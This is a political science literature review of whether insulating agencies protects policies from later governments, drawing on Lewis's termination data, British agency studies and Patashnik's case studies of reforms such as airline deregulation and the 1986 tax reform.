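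Tom Ginsburg argued in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that people who write a constitution without knowing who will win under it should want a strong court that is easy to bring cases to. A court that can strike down laws gives the losers of an election another way to challenge the winners. Ginsburg compared South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia. In South Korea, rival camps negotiated the 1987 constitution, and none could count on winning the presidency. They created a constitutional court that became powerful and hears complaints from individual citizens. In Taiwan, where one party dominated the transition to democracy, the court asserted itself more slowly. The contrast fits the theory, but the three countries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of electoral uncertainty.

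Competition can also make courts less independent. Maria Popova, in *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence* (2010), compared lawsuits over candidate registration in Ukraine's 2002 parliamentary election and Russia's in 2003. Candidates with ties to the government had a larger advantage in Ukrainian courts. This contradicts insurance theory, which predicts more independent judges in Ukraine because its politics were more competitive. Popova argues that a government in danger of losing has more to gain from a friendly ruling now. Aylin Aydın, in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013), found that competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent ones in developing democracies.

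An independent court serves as insurance only after a government loses power, whereas a compliant judge may help it stay in power. A government that expects to survive a spell in opposition can plan for defeat, but one that fears ruin or prosecution if it loses will care more about preventing defeat. Moe and de Figueiredo's theories leave out this choice, which could also arise with agencies that can influence an election, such as an electoral commission or a broadcasting regulator.

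### What did they expect?

Insurance theory is about what politicians believed when they designed an agency, and nearly all of these studies infer those beliefs indirectly. A party's recent record can mislead in either direction. A party that wins in a landslide after decades in the minority may think that voters have changed for good, while one that has governed for years may know from its own polls that it is about to lose. Using later election results assumes that politicians foresaw them. It can also confuse cause and effect, because a party's reforms may influence its next election result.

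Feinstein and Nou acknowledge that they treat the threat from future appointees as constant between elections, although it should rise and fall with the polls. Researchers could compare new agencies with polls or forecasts from the same months, or search letters and private memoranda for signs that politicians feared those appointees. That is one reason to take up Corrigan and Revesz's call for more case studies. Lewis is right that a few cases support only weak general conclusions, but a good archive can show what a particular coalition feared.

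Politicians sometimes act when they already know the election result. In November 2024, Democrats won the offices of governor, lieutenant governor and attorney general in North Carolina, and Republicans lost the legislative supermajority that had let them override vetoes. *Lame-Duck Power Grabs in North Carolina and Beyond* (Clinger 2024) describes how, within weeks, the outgoing legislature moved to limit the powers of those offices in a bill presented as hurricane relief. There is no need to guess what these legislators expected, because their defeat had already happened. But most coalitions design their agencies well before the election that might remove them, when defeat is only one possibility.

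## Do insulated agencies last longer?

A coalition insulates an agency in case it loses an election, but the same election could give its opponents enough votes to repeal the insulation. Lewis argues that this is a problem for Moe's account and for that of McCubbins and colleagues. The usual reply is that veto points make laws hard to repeal. Lewis accepts that they help but doubts they are enough, because his earlier research found that American agencies were much more likely to end after a change of party. He concludes that if insulated agencies do outlast others, there must be another reason.

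### Why Congress might spare an insulated agency

Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer because Congress tends to be happier with what they do. Abolishing an agency takes time and political effort, so members put up with policies they mildly dislike. Suppose the median member of Congress wants a policy of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and would abolish an agency only if its policy were more than 25 points away. One president wants 30 and the next wants 80. An agency that follows the president is safe under the first and in danger under the second.

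An agency insulated from presidents but not from Congress stays near 50, while one insulated from both stays near the position of the Congress that created it. The second agency is also fairly safe, because the median member's views shift slowly, while a new president may differ sharply from the last one. A president could protect his agencies by keeping their policies within the range that Congress tolerates. Lewis thinks presidents sometimes misjudge that range, or go beyond it in the hope that Congress isn't paying attention.

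This explanation gives too little weight to the president's veto. Congress cannot easily abolish an agency that does what the president wants, so obeying the president should also offer some protection. Lewis also assumes that insulated agencies stay closer to Congress's wishes. He cannot test this, because no valid measure of policy covers hundreds of different agencies, but he can test whether insulated agencies last longer.

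### How many agencies die?

For decades, many political scientists believed that government agencies almost never die. In his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies he examined, only 27, or about 6 per cent, had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about 60 per cent had ended by 1997.

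Much of the gap comes from Kaufman's sample, which leaves out any agency that was created and died between his two dates. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year, of which five last exactly five years and five last indefinitely. A researcher lists the agencies that exist after twenty years and again after seventy. The two lists contain 400 different agencies, of which 25 have died, so the death rate appears to be 6 per cent. In fact, the government has created 700 agencies and 325 of them have died, including 300 that are on neither list.

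Kaufman's 1923 agencies are a fairer group, because he could see what became of each over fifty years. About 15 per cent ended, still far below Lewis's figure. But these agencies had already survived until 1923, and some were probably past the years when they were most likely to end. Lewis adds that early agencies were more likely to have been created by statute, which makes an agency harder to abolish. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be more likely to end.

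Lewis's broad definition of death raises his figure too. He started with the government's list of terminated agencies and removed those that had only changed their name or moved whole to another organisation. An agency that lost its separate identity counted as dead even if its staff and most of its work continued elsewhere. For example, the government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration. Lewis counts these as four deaths, although the aim was to strengthen drug enforcement.

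His publications also report slightly different death rates. The 2002 article gives 62 per cent, which appears to be a slip, since its own count of 251 deaths among 426 agencies comes to 59 per cent. The 2004 article counts 250 deaths among 423 agencies, also 59 per cent. A third article, Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), excludes temporary agencies and makes some corrections, leaving 227 deaths among 398 agencies, or 57 per cent.

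### What a change of party does

A simple death rate treats an agency founded in 1996 and still alive in 1997 as a survivor, just like one that has lasted fifty years. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this problem by counting each agency only for the years covered by the data. The 1996 agency therefore counts toward estimates of survival in the first year or so, but not in the tenth.

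The method estimates the termination hazard, the chance that an agency ends in a given period if it has survived until then. If 100 agencies exist at the start of a year and five end during it, the hazard for that year is 5 per cent. Researchers can then compare the hazard under different conditions, such as a friendly or an unfriendly president.

Lewis found that an agency's risk of being terminated was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was also about twice as high under unified government as under divided government, probably because a divided government is more likely to include a defender of the agency in one of the branches. A new majority in the House made a clear difference only when its party also held the presidency.

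Agencies were most at risk when unified control passed from one party to the other. Lewis reports a combined increase of 236 per cent in the hazard of termination, a figure he apparently reached by adding the separate percentage increases. The effects multiply in this kind of model, so his coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times the baseline.

If the normal hazard is 5 per cent a year, 81 of 100 agencies would survive a four-year term, and 71 would survive a term under an unfriendly president. After a complete change of party control, 48 would survive if Lewis's 236 per cent increase is right, and about 33 if the effects multiply.

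These estimates control for war, unemployment, the party of the president and of the House, the number of new agencies, and whether the president had just taken office. They also control for whether an agency was temporary, had its own line in the budget, or was created by statute. Creation by statute roughly halved the hazard of termination.

Coalitions therefore have good reason to fear unfriendly turnover. But when Lewis measured turnover by ideology instead of party, the danger came mostly from changes in the presidency. A large ideological change in the White House raised an agency's hazard of termination by 46 per cent, compared with only 4 per cent for a large change in the House. This counts against the argument that agencies survive by pleasing Congress. However, the House's median position moves so little that even a strong preference for agencies near the median might barely affect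 these figures.

### Which protections help?

In his 2004 article, Lewis estimated the expected lifespans of agencies with different protective features. The table gives his main results for four of these features. The multipliers, calculated from his coefficients, compare otherwise similar agencies with and without each feature.

| Feature | Agencies with it | Typical lifetime multiplied by | Chance of surviving fifty years |
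|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | About 180 | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | 39 | 4.1 | About 60 per cent, against 20 per cent |
| Fixed terms | 59 | 1.5 | About 35 per cent, against 25 per cent |
| Party-balance rule | 23 | 3.2 | More than twice as high |

Some agencies had a fifth feature: they were exempt from the president's power to propose reorganisations that took effect unless Congress objected. This exemption appeared to help even more, but the estimate is unreliable because only one exempt agency in the data, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, had ended.

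Fixed terms, one of the best-known forms of insulation, have the weakest effect on how long agencies last. Lewis's estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test. The protection may also not last long. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, whom Lewis cites, found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

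Lewis found that boards and commissions were less durable than agencies under a single head, after controlling for their other features. His coefficients imply that having a board halves an agency's typical lifetime. A board whose members serve fixed terms would last only about three-quarters as long as an ordinary agency, while one that also had a party-balance rule would last about two and a half times as long. A coalition that creates a board with fixed terms may therefore protect its policy less than it expects. However, most agencies with fixed terms are boards, so the effects of the two features are hard to separate.

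Party balance matters to Lewis's argument because it does not make an agency legally harder to abolish. He reasons that if it helps agencies survive, the cause must be the policies they produce. But balanced agencies may also survive because both parties have friends on the board who would object to closing it. Congress may also give balanced boards to agencies whose work both parties want done fairly. The Federal Election Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board both have party-balance rules, and either might have lasted without one.

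Horn expected an agency's task to influence its design, which suggests a similar objection. Lewis therefore controlled for whether an agency regulated, decided cases or sold services. Regulators had about a 48 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for other agencies, but the protective features still made a difference. He also controlled for divided government at the agency's creation and, in other versions of the analysis, for the size of the majority, how long it had held power and how many seats had changed hands at the last election. He had no measure of an agency's support among the groups it served, and that support might lead to both more protection and a longer life.

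A further model adds political conditions that change from year to year. In it, an unfriendly president raises the hazard by 65 per cent, while fixed terms reduce it by about 37 per cent. An agency with fixed terms under an unfriendly president would then face roughly the same hazard as an unprotected agency under a friendly one (1.65 × 0.63 = 1.04). This result is consistent with insurance theory but does not test it, because the model assumes that fixed terms reduce the hazard by the same proportion whoever governs. The theory requires fixed terms to work when opponents hold power, so a test would have to estimate their effect separately for those years.

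Measuring an agency's insulation only against presidents overlooks the threat from Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, belonged to the legislative branch and was exempt from normal White House budget review. But Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and abolished the office the following year, saying they wanted to save money. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many of them also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its original task.

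### The dangerous years

Political scientists have disagreed about whether an agency becomes safer or more vulnerable with age. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi thought the risk was highest at the start and fell as the agency won the loyalty of the groups it served. Carpenter and Lewis point out that theories of insulation imply the opposite. An agency should be safest just after its creation, while the coalition that designed its protections still holds power, and should become more exposed as that coalition breaks up.

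Their own theory predicts that the hazard first rises and then falls. When politicians create an agency, they do not know how often it will make serious mistakes or defy them. They find out mainly from rare events, such as scandals or disasters, because officials' ordinary work seldom makes the news. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so it makes sense to wait for strong evidence.

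In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians compare an agency's record with the losses they would expect from an average agency. They close it when

*L* − *at* > *C* + *W*,

where *L* is the total loss the agency has caused, *a* is the average yearly loss, *t* is the agency's age, *C* is the cost of closing it and *W* is the value of waiting for more evidence. Because of *W*, politicians keep some agencies whose record is already bad enough to justify the cost of closing them.

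Suppose an average agency causes 2 units of loss a year, closing an agency causes a loss of 10, and waiting is worth 4. Politicians will then close an agency once its total losses exceed the average by 14. A scandal in a new agency's first year causes 9 units of loss, which puts it 7 above the average. After a quiet second year, a similar scandal in the third puts it 12 above, and politicians still wait. A third scandal in the fourth year puts it 19 above, and they close it. An agency with ten quiet years behind it would be 20 units below the average, so it could survive all three scandals in its eleventh year.

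The hazard is therefore low at first, because even a bad agency needs time to build up a bad record. It rises as politicians identify the worst agencies and falls once most of those are gone. The data broadly fit this pattern, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. In the simplest estimates the hazard peaks at about five years, though that peak is statistically indistinguishable from the hazard in the second year. Other models put the peak anywhere from five to twelve years, and the article's conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. The evidence can't place the peak much more precisely than some time in the first dozen years.

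A president's departure after four or eight years could produce a similar peak. Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party and still found the rise and fall, which supports their explanation. But they did not test whether closures tend to follow scandals, so the evidence that politicians were learning is indirect. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board is one case that fits, since Congress abolished it in 1989 after a highly publicised crisis among the savings institutions it supervised.

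The model also predicts that governments close fewer agencies when money is short, because closure brings immediate costs such as severance pay and the transfer of programmes. This contradicts the common belief that deficits lead to closures. Carpenter and Lewis found fewer agency deaths when deficits were larger. This may be partly because governments merge small agencies into large new ones when they have money to spend. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect of the budget shrank, and in one of the three statistical models it was no longer significant.

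### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

A British government with a majority faces fewer veto points than an American president, so British agencies should be in even more danger when unfriendly politicians take over. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the survival of British executive agencies, which deliver public services under ministers' supervision, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention.

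Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to close, which is consistent with Lewis's finding on exemption from White House budget review.

These results suggest that turnover can be unfriendly even within a party, because a new minister may close an agency to make a mark. American research that compares only the parties of presidents would miss this motive. The British findings also raise a problem for Carpenter and Lewis's theory, in which politicians close agencies that have performed badly. However, ministers may ignore missed targets but still respond to scandals, which are a different kind of evidence.

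In *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, by contrast, Greasley and Hanretty found that a British public body was no more likely to end when the government's left–right position was further from that of the government that had created it. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero. They studied 723 bodies between 1985 and 2008, including regulators, grant-giving councils and advisory committees, but excluded executive agencies.

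One study counts a change of minister as turnover, and the other counts a change of governing party. Ministers can change at any time, but power passed from one party to another only once between 1985 and 2008, in 1997. The studies also cover different kinds of bodies. Ministers are supposed to direct executive agencies, but they create many arm's-length bodies to convince outsiders that politicians will stay out of a decision. Abolishing an energy regulator may frighten investors, as might taking back control of interest rates from the Bank of England. Greasley and Hanretty found that regulators were about half as likely to end in any given year as bodies that represented groups such as consumers.

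They also suggest that the parties may spare each other's agencies to avoid retaliation, as de Figueiredo's reciprocity game predicts. The result is consistent with that idea, but it could also reflect fear of losing investors' confidence.

British bodies were still shorter-lived than American ones. About 7 per cent of those in Greasley and Hanretty's data ended each year, compared with about 4 per cent in Lewis's American data. Britain has fewer veto points, so one would expect its bodies to end more often, but almost half of the British observations are of advisory committees, which are easy to close and which Lewis left out.

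It can also be hard to tell whether a particular agency was abolished because it failed or for political reasons. A parliamentary committee criticised the head of Britain's National Lottery regulator in 1997, and he resigned the next year after a libel case between two bidders for the lottery licence. The new Labour government then replaced his office with a commission. The government had a scandal to respond to, but it also wanted a stronger regulator and had no stake in its Conservative predecessor's arrangements.

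In *Mass Administration Reorganization, Media Attention and the Paradox of Information*, Bertelli and Sinclair (2015) study what happens when a government decides the future of many bodies at once, as the British government did after the 2010 election. They argue that a body's prominence among partisan audiences directly affects the decision to close it. Heavy media coverage can also disrupt the government's normal ways of monitoring a body and make the decision less clear. If so, bad publicity may be a poorer guide to an agency's quality than Carpenter and Lewis assume in their model.

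### Survival without the original purpose

Even a perfect record of which agencies survived would not show which policies did. Lewis acknowledges that his data measure the survival of organisations and that the government rarely gives up a task once it has taken it on. An agency and its work can have separate fates:

| | The work largely continues | The work largely stops |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency survives** | The US Geological Survey, which outlasted Republican plans to abolish it in the 1990s | Arguably the Interstate Commerce Commission, after budget cuts and before its abolition |
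| **The agency ends** | Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council, whose work passed to a larger horticultural body | The US Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed along with most of its functions |

One reason Carpenter and Lewis give for counting only formal closures is that governments rarely deprive an agency of resources until it is ineffective, and that when they do, they often abolish it afterwards. But an agency may spend years in that condition, and a survival study counts each of those years as a success.

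Britain's Food Standards Agency lost part of its purpose without being abolished. Labour created it in 2000, after a decade of food scares, to take food safety away from a ministry that also promoted farming. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new Conservative–Liberal Democrat government might abolish it. The government kept the agency but returned food labelling and checks on whether food matched its description to departments under ministers. A few years later, investigators found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. A survival study would record no change to the agency, although supporters who had wanted independent control of labelling would say that the protection had failed.

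Closure can also be good news for an agency's supporters, as the merger of the old narcotics agencies was for those who wanted tougher drug enforcement. Lewis did not try to separate hostile closures from friendly ones, because the same closure could be both. People who wanted less enforcement, and had accepted the old agencies as a compromise, had reason to see the merger as a defeat.

An agency's durability can also become a burden to the politicians who wanted it to last. Truman had tried as a senator to keep waterway regulation out of presidents' control. Once he was president, he complained about the fragmented transport policy he had helped to create and came to favour a single department that would answer to him.

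Finally, an agency may survive because it has given up the policy its creators meant to protect. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that British bodies may have outlasted changes of government partly by adjusting to what each new government wanted. Adjusting in this way helps protect an agency from its creators' opponents, but it gives the creators little of what they wanted from insulation.

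## Which reforms survive, according to Patashnik?

An agency can outlive the policy its creators wanted it to protect, so finding out which policies last requires tracking the policies themselves. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) tracks a set of American reforms that experts praised and Congress passed.

Patashnik studies general-interest reforms, which spread benefits widely and take privileges from organised groups. Cheaper flights are worth a little to each of millions of passengers, while a protected route may be worth a lot to one airline. Passengers can win a reform if enough politicians take up their cause, but the airline will still have lobbyists in Washington five years later. It can keep fighting the reform after the law passes, when the public has usually stopped following the issue.

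Patashnik argues that a reform survives if it changes the institutions and interests around it. It can dismantle the institutions through which the losers might recover their privileges. It can also produce policy feedback, in which the policy, once in force, changes who supports it, who opposes it and what they have invested in it.

Investment can turn a reform's opponents into defenders. Suppose an airline earns $50 million a year under regulation and $40 million under competition, so it wants regulation back. It then builds a hub, an airport where its passengers change planes. The hub raises its earnings under competition to $60 million but would be useless if officials chose its routes again. The airline cannot recover the construction money either way, but it would now earn $10 million a year less if regulation returned, so it defends the reform.

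Patashnik classifies outcomes by how far groups change their alliances and how much they invest in the new arrangement. Heavy investment can entrench a reform even if the old groups stay together. If their alliances break up as well, the reform reconfigures the politics of the whole field. Where groups have invested little, later politicians can reverse the reform or let it erode. His main cases look like this in outline:

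| Reform | The old groups | Investment in the new arrangement | Result by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Some carriers failed and new ones entered | New route networks and booking systems, largely in the 1980s | Lasted |
| Tax reform, 1986 | Stayed in place | Little that depended on the reform | Eroded |
| Acid rain trading, 1990 | Power companies stayed, but now held permits | Cleaner fuel, filtering equipment and saved permits, mostly in the 1990s | Lasted |
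| Procurement reform, 1990s | Stayed, but new suppliers joined them | New working methods and some new vendors, from the mid-1990s | Mixed |
| Farm reform, 1996 | Stayed in place | Little that depended on the reform | Subsidies returned by 2002 |

### Airlines and acid rain

Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided where each American airline could fly and what it could charge. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says that the authorities usually refused requests for new routes or attached restrictions. President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. The Act also set an end date for the board, which closed at the end of 1984.

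Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), regard this kind of dismantling as the most robust institutional change a reform can make. Once the board was gone, an airline that wanted its protected routes back had to persuade Congress to create a new one, which meant winning at every veto point. The veto points that Moe expected to protect agencies instead made it hard to bring this one back.

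Meanwhile, the surviving airlines built networks around hubs and developed computer systems for taking reservations and adjusting fares, which the Cato Institute describes as new core capabilities of the industry. Kelman, in *How to sustain reforms* (2008), a review of Patashnik's book, adds that deregulation bankrupted the carriers that had gained most from regulation and brought in new airlines that owed their existence to the reform.

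Airline deregulation lasted even though it disappointed many investors. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Airline Shareholders Were the Big Losers from Deregulation*, passengers gained in good times and bad while shareholders missed out on the benefits of growth. One deregulator entered the business in 1984 with Air America, an airline that soon failed. In 1992, this deregulator wrote in The American Prospect that the government should now do more to preserve competition, but still opposed a return to regulated fares and routes.

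Bankruptcies may have helped the reform politically, because airlines that failed soon stopped lobbying. Investment and the closing of the board happened together, so we cannot tell from this case how much each helped the reform survive. Passengers also liked low fares, which would have made it hard for a politician to propose raising them.

Acid rain trading lasted even though Congress dismantled no agency to create it. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could release and left the programme to the existing Environmental Protection Agency. Power companies received most of their permits free, each covering one ton. A company that could cut pollution cheaply could sell its spare permits or save them for later. The dirtiest plants had to comply from 1995 and most others from 2000, so companies signed contracts for low-sulphur coal and installed equipment to clean their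 smoke.

A company that had saved thousands of permits would have lost them if Congress had scrapped the market. The statute offered no protection, since it expressly said that a permit was not a property right. The holders' interest in keeping their permits was a better safeguard. In *Reinventing Reform*, another review of the book, Kamarck quotes Patashnik's observation that the original bargain survived "long after its enacting coalition left the political stage".

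That was a fair verdict in 2008, but the market later lost most of its importance. Newer pollution rules required deeper cuts, and by 2012 the permits were almost worthless. The air stayed cleaner, so the reform still served its purpose after the trading scheme declined. Companies had a reason to defend the market against repeal because they had invested in it, but their investment did not protect them from regulators who wanted deeper cuts.

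### Taxes and farms

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks and used the money to lower rates, cutting the top rate on personal income from 50 per cent to 28 per cent. Both parties took credit for the law, and the Republicans kept the White House in 1988. Theories that focus on turnover would therefore predict that the law would be safe for a few years, especially as the new president, George H. W. Bush, had been vice president when it passed. But Patashnik and Zelizer point out that Bush pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

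According to Kamarck, by 2005 a presidential panel had counted more than 15,000 changes to the tax code since the 1986 reform. Many were probably harmless, but many others hindered or reversed parts of the reform. Congress had not changed its procedures for passing tax bills, so an industry that wanted its old privilege back could ask the same committees as before.

Lower rates also gave industries little reason to defend the whole reform. Suppose each of 100 industries has a tax break that is worth 5 units to it and costs the Treasury 6. If Congress abolishes all the breaks and divides the savings equally among the industries as lower taxes, each gains 6 and loses 5. But any one industry can then lobby for its old break, which would bring it 5 units while paying only 0.06, because all 100 industries share the cost. If every industry wins its break back, they all end up where they started.

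A manufacturer could enjoy the lower tax rate without changing its business, and then ask for an exemption too. An airline that had built a hub could not benefit from deregulation and also seek a return to regulation, because regulation would have ruined the hub. Congress also raised the top tax rate to 39.6 per cent in 1993, which made every deduction more valuable. A $1,000 deduction saves a taxpayer $280 at a rate of 28 per cent and $396 at 39.6 per cent.

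The 1996 farm reform, often called the Freedom to Farm Act, ended subsidies that rose when crop prices fell. It gave farmers fixed payments instead, set to shrink over seven years, and let them plant most crops they liked. When prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, Congress voted emergency aid, and by 2002 it had restored substantial subsidies. Landy and Levin write in *Creating Competitive Markets* that the decision to end subsidies was rescinded after a few years. Patashnik treats the case as mixed, and farmers did keep much of their freedom to choose crops.

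Farmers had invested heavily in land and machinery, but hardly any of that investment depended on the end of subsidies. The fixed payments also let them wait and see. Congress had suspended the older farm laws without repealing them, and farmers could still take their complaints to the agriculture committees.

The farm reform was more vulnerable to a shock than airline deregulation because the means of granting subsidies still existed and farmers had not had to learn to live without them. The reform did not cause the fall in farm prices, but airlines had bad luck too. Fuel prices jumped soon after deregulation, and a recession followed. Some airlines failed, but Congress did not bring back fare controls.

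### Half a victory in procurement

In the 1990s, President Bill Clinton's administration tried to simplify government purchasing. The military had used twenty pages of specifications for chocolate chip cookies, according to Kamarck, who ran the wider government reform programme. Officials scrapped most such specifications and let staff buy everyday items with credit cards. They also wanted purchasing officers to look for good value and take sensible risks.

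The reform dismantled part of the old system when Congress took computer contracts away from a tribunal that had been sympathetic to losing bidders' complaints. It also changed some interests, since career staff liked the new methods and some computer companies began selling to the government for the first time. Both groups supported the reform, but they had less at stake than an airline with a hub.

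The lawyers who made a living from bidders' complaints stayed in business, and so did the older contractors. Members of Congress still got more attention for exposing a bad purchase than for praising a good one, so an official who took a risk could expect little credit for saving money but might face a hearing if the purchase went wrong. Patashnik found that the focus had returned to following procedures and avoiding trouble.

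Overall, Patashnik concluded that the procurement reformers had won some victories but that lasting transformation had proved difficult. Kelman, who had helped lead the reforms and so had reason to defend them, found it hard to disagree with even a sentence of Patashnik's analysis.

### When no supporters appear

The idea that policies create their own politics goes back to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider in 1935. The standard American example is Social Security, the public pension. Andrea Campbell showed that by giving older people money and confidence, it helped make them the country's most politically active age group. But Campbell also pointed out that scholars of this policy feedback have tended to study cases where it occurred.

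Patashnik and Zelizer study laws that failed to win lasting support, some because they spread their benefits too thinly. In the 1960s, the Model Cities programme was supposed to test intensive help for about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total budget. Nobody received enough to fight for the programme, and it was merged into another fund a few years later.

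A reform is also in danger when its benefits are delayed. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay monthly pensions until 1942. By the late 1930s it was losing popularity to a rival programme for the elderly poor, which paid at once. Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940, made them more generous and later extended them further. These changes probably mattered more than the original design, and they depended on the programme's supporters holding power long enough to make them.

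A close vote can also stop feedback from starting. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend a law later if many members had voted against it. Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that a divisive vote makes businesses doubt the law will last, so they put off the changes that would give them a stake in it. A party that lost the vote also has the organisation to keep opposing the law.

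Most programmes nevertheless survive for a long time. In an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Patashnik cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on American spending programmes. In each of its first ten years, a programme had about a 1 per cent chance of ending, and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing substantially. About 15 per cent ended within twenty years. The agencies Lewis studied ended much more often, although the studies count different things. The difference fits Lewis's view that governments close organisations more readily than they give up tasks.

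A programme's most useful supporters may be organisations rather than the people it was meant to help. Galvin and Thurston (2020), in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, argue that policies do not often generate their own political support, and that when they do, organisations can matter more than voters. Few taxpayers think about the American tax deduction for gifts to charity, which dates from 1917, but charities defend it fiercely. Hospitals and insurers also helped save the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law.

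Galvin and Thurston also find little evidence that voters reward a party for policies that benefit them. Republicans who gained insurance under the 2010 law became more likely to support the law, but not necessarily the Democrats. Popular policies may therefore not help a party win elections, but supporters in the other party can help those policies survive after it loses.

### Policies that strengthen their enemies

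A policy can also create new opposition. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik (2019) treats this as an extreme form of negative feedback, in which people mobilise against a policy, weaken its supporters and make it less likely to last or grow. They may fear losing money, or feel that the policy does not respect their values or place in society. He returned to the subject in a 2023 book, *Countermobilization*.

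The reform that collapsed fastest in his 2008 book followed this pattern. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover prescription drugs and very large medical bills. President Ronald Reagan insisted that the elderly pay for it themselves. The richest would pay up to $800 extra a year, and most would pay much less. Congress passed the bill easily but repealed it by large margins about a year later.

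Kamarck attributes the revolt to wealthy pensioners who objected to paying for coverage they already had. Patashnik and Zelizer stress that opponents falsely told all pensioners they would owe the full $800, which turned even poorer people against a law that would have helped them. The two explanations are compatible, because a small group had a real grievance and the means to publicise it, while most beneficiaries had not yet received anything that might have made them doubt the rumour.

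Backlash also complicates Moe's view that business opposition helps explain the awkward design of the agencies of the early 1970s. One of Patashnik's examples of backlash is how business organised in response to the growth of regulation in that decade. If he is right, the agencies partly created their own opposition, and a coalition that judged its opponents' strength when the law passed would have underestimated it.

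Patashnik proposes several ways to limit backlash. Reformers can weaken the institutions their opponents rely on, divide the opponents' interests, or win over some of the other party. They can also wait until a programme is secure before making it more redistributive, and pay for it with taxes that people hardly notice. Hidden taxes may well work, but they protect a policy by making it harder for voters to judge what it costs them, so they are open to the same democratic objection as insulation.

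### Legal protection or invested supporters?

Moe and Horn explain how a coalition can use legal structure to protect a policy from its successors. Patashnik looks instead at how people's actions after a law takes effect can protect it. He and Zelizer accept that an agency's original design can help a policy last, but they criticise McCubbins, Noll and Weingast for treating the interests behind a law as fixed. Coalitions change, and a law may itself change what its supporters and opponents want.

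The Affordable Care Act contained both kinds of protection. Congress created an independent board to hold down Medicare spending and gave it an unusually strong legal position. If spending grew too fast, the government had to carry out the board's recommendations unless Congress passed its own plan. But the board had few supporters. Medical industry groups wanted to weaken it, critics called it a rationing board, and Congress repealed it before it ever met. The law also expanded Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals, state governors and millions of recipients supported the expansion, and it survived.

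This comparison is better than most because the two provisions had the same authors and faced the same hostile party. It is still imperfect, because the board existed to impose losses and would have been hard to defend under any design. Strong legal protection may also be a sign that a law's authors expected trouble.

A reform with strong supporters can still fail if the state does not enforce it. During Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote. They won elections and built dense local organisations, which gave the reform strong positive feedback. But Patashnik and Zelizer explain that the reform relied on the army and the federal courts. The troops left, the courts were unsympathetic, and white Southerners used violence and new laws to take the vote away.

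These examples suggest that structure and supporters are usually complements, and Horn's arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose an airline can build a hub for $100 million, and the hub would earn an extra $30 million in the first year and in every later year that deregulation survives. If the reform has a 60 per cent chance of surviving each further year, the expected earnings are $75 million (30/0.4), so the airline does not build the hub. If the chance is 80 per cent, the expected earnings rise to $150 million, and the airline builds it. Legal protection that makes a reform somewhat safer can therefore attract investment that later protects it much more.

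The same process worked in reverse in Britain, where companies that doubted a climate policy would last were slower to acquire a stake in it. The Climate Change Act of 2008 set legally binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions and created an expert committee to advise on them. Lockwood (2013), in *Is the Climate Change Act safe?*, reported that the Act had been helping to drive energy companies' investment in offshore wind, but that uncertainty about the electricity market and a dispute over a future emissions limit then held that investment back.

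The two forms of protection can also conflict. If the rigid rules that insulate an agency make it work badly, fewer people will come to rely on it. An agency that stays out of politics to protect its neutrality may neglect to find allies.

Firms that have paid to adapt to a law may defend its existence while working to make it less strict. Patashnik and Zelizer noted in 2013 that banks had spent heavily to comply with the new financial rules of 2010. The industry apparently wanted to weaken the law rather than repeal it, because repeal would have created new uncertainty. A coalition that wants a law to stay strict might therefore still need insulation.

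### Could anyone have known beforehand?

Patashnik gives no threshold for how much investment is enough to protect a reform. In 2008, once the outcomes were known, it was easy to say that airlines had invested enough to protect deregulation and that taxpayers had invested too little to protect tax reform. If Congress had regulated fares again in 1985, a critic could have cited the airlines' losses as evidence that the reform had made too many enemies.

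Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that analysts should judge a proposed policy's durability as well as its chances of passing. Patashnik told Grossmann that the main risks are often predictable. One warning sign is that a policy's beneficiaries are widely scattered while particular groups face large, early losses.

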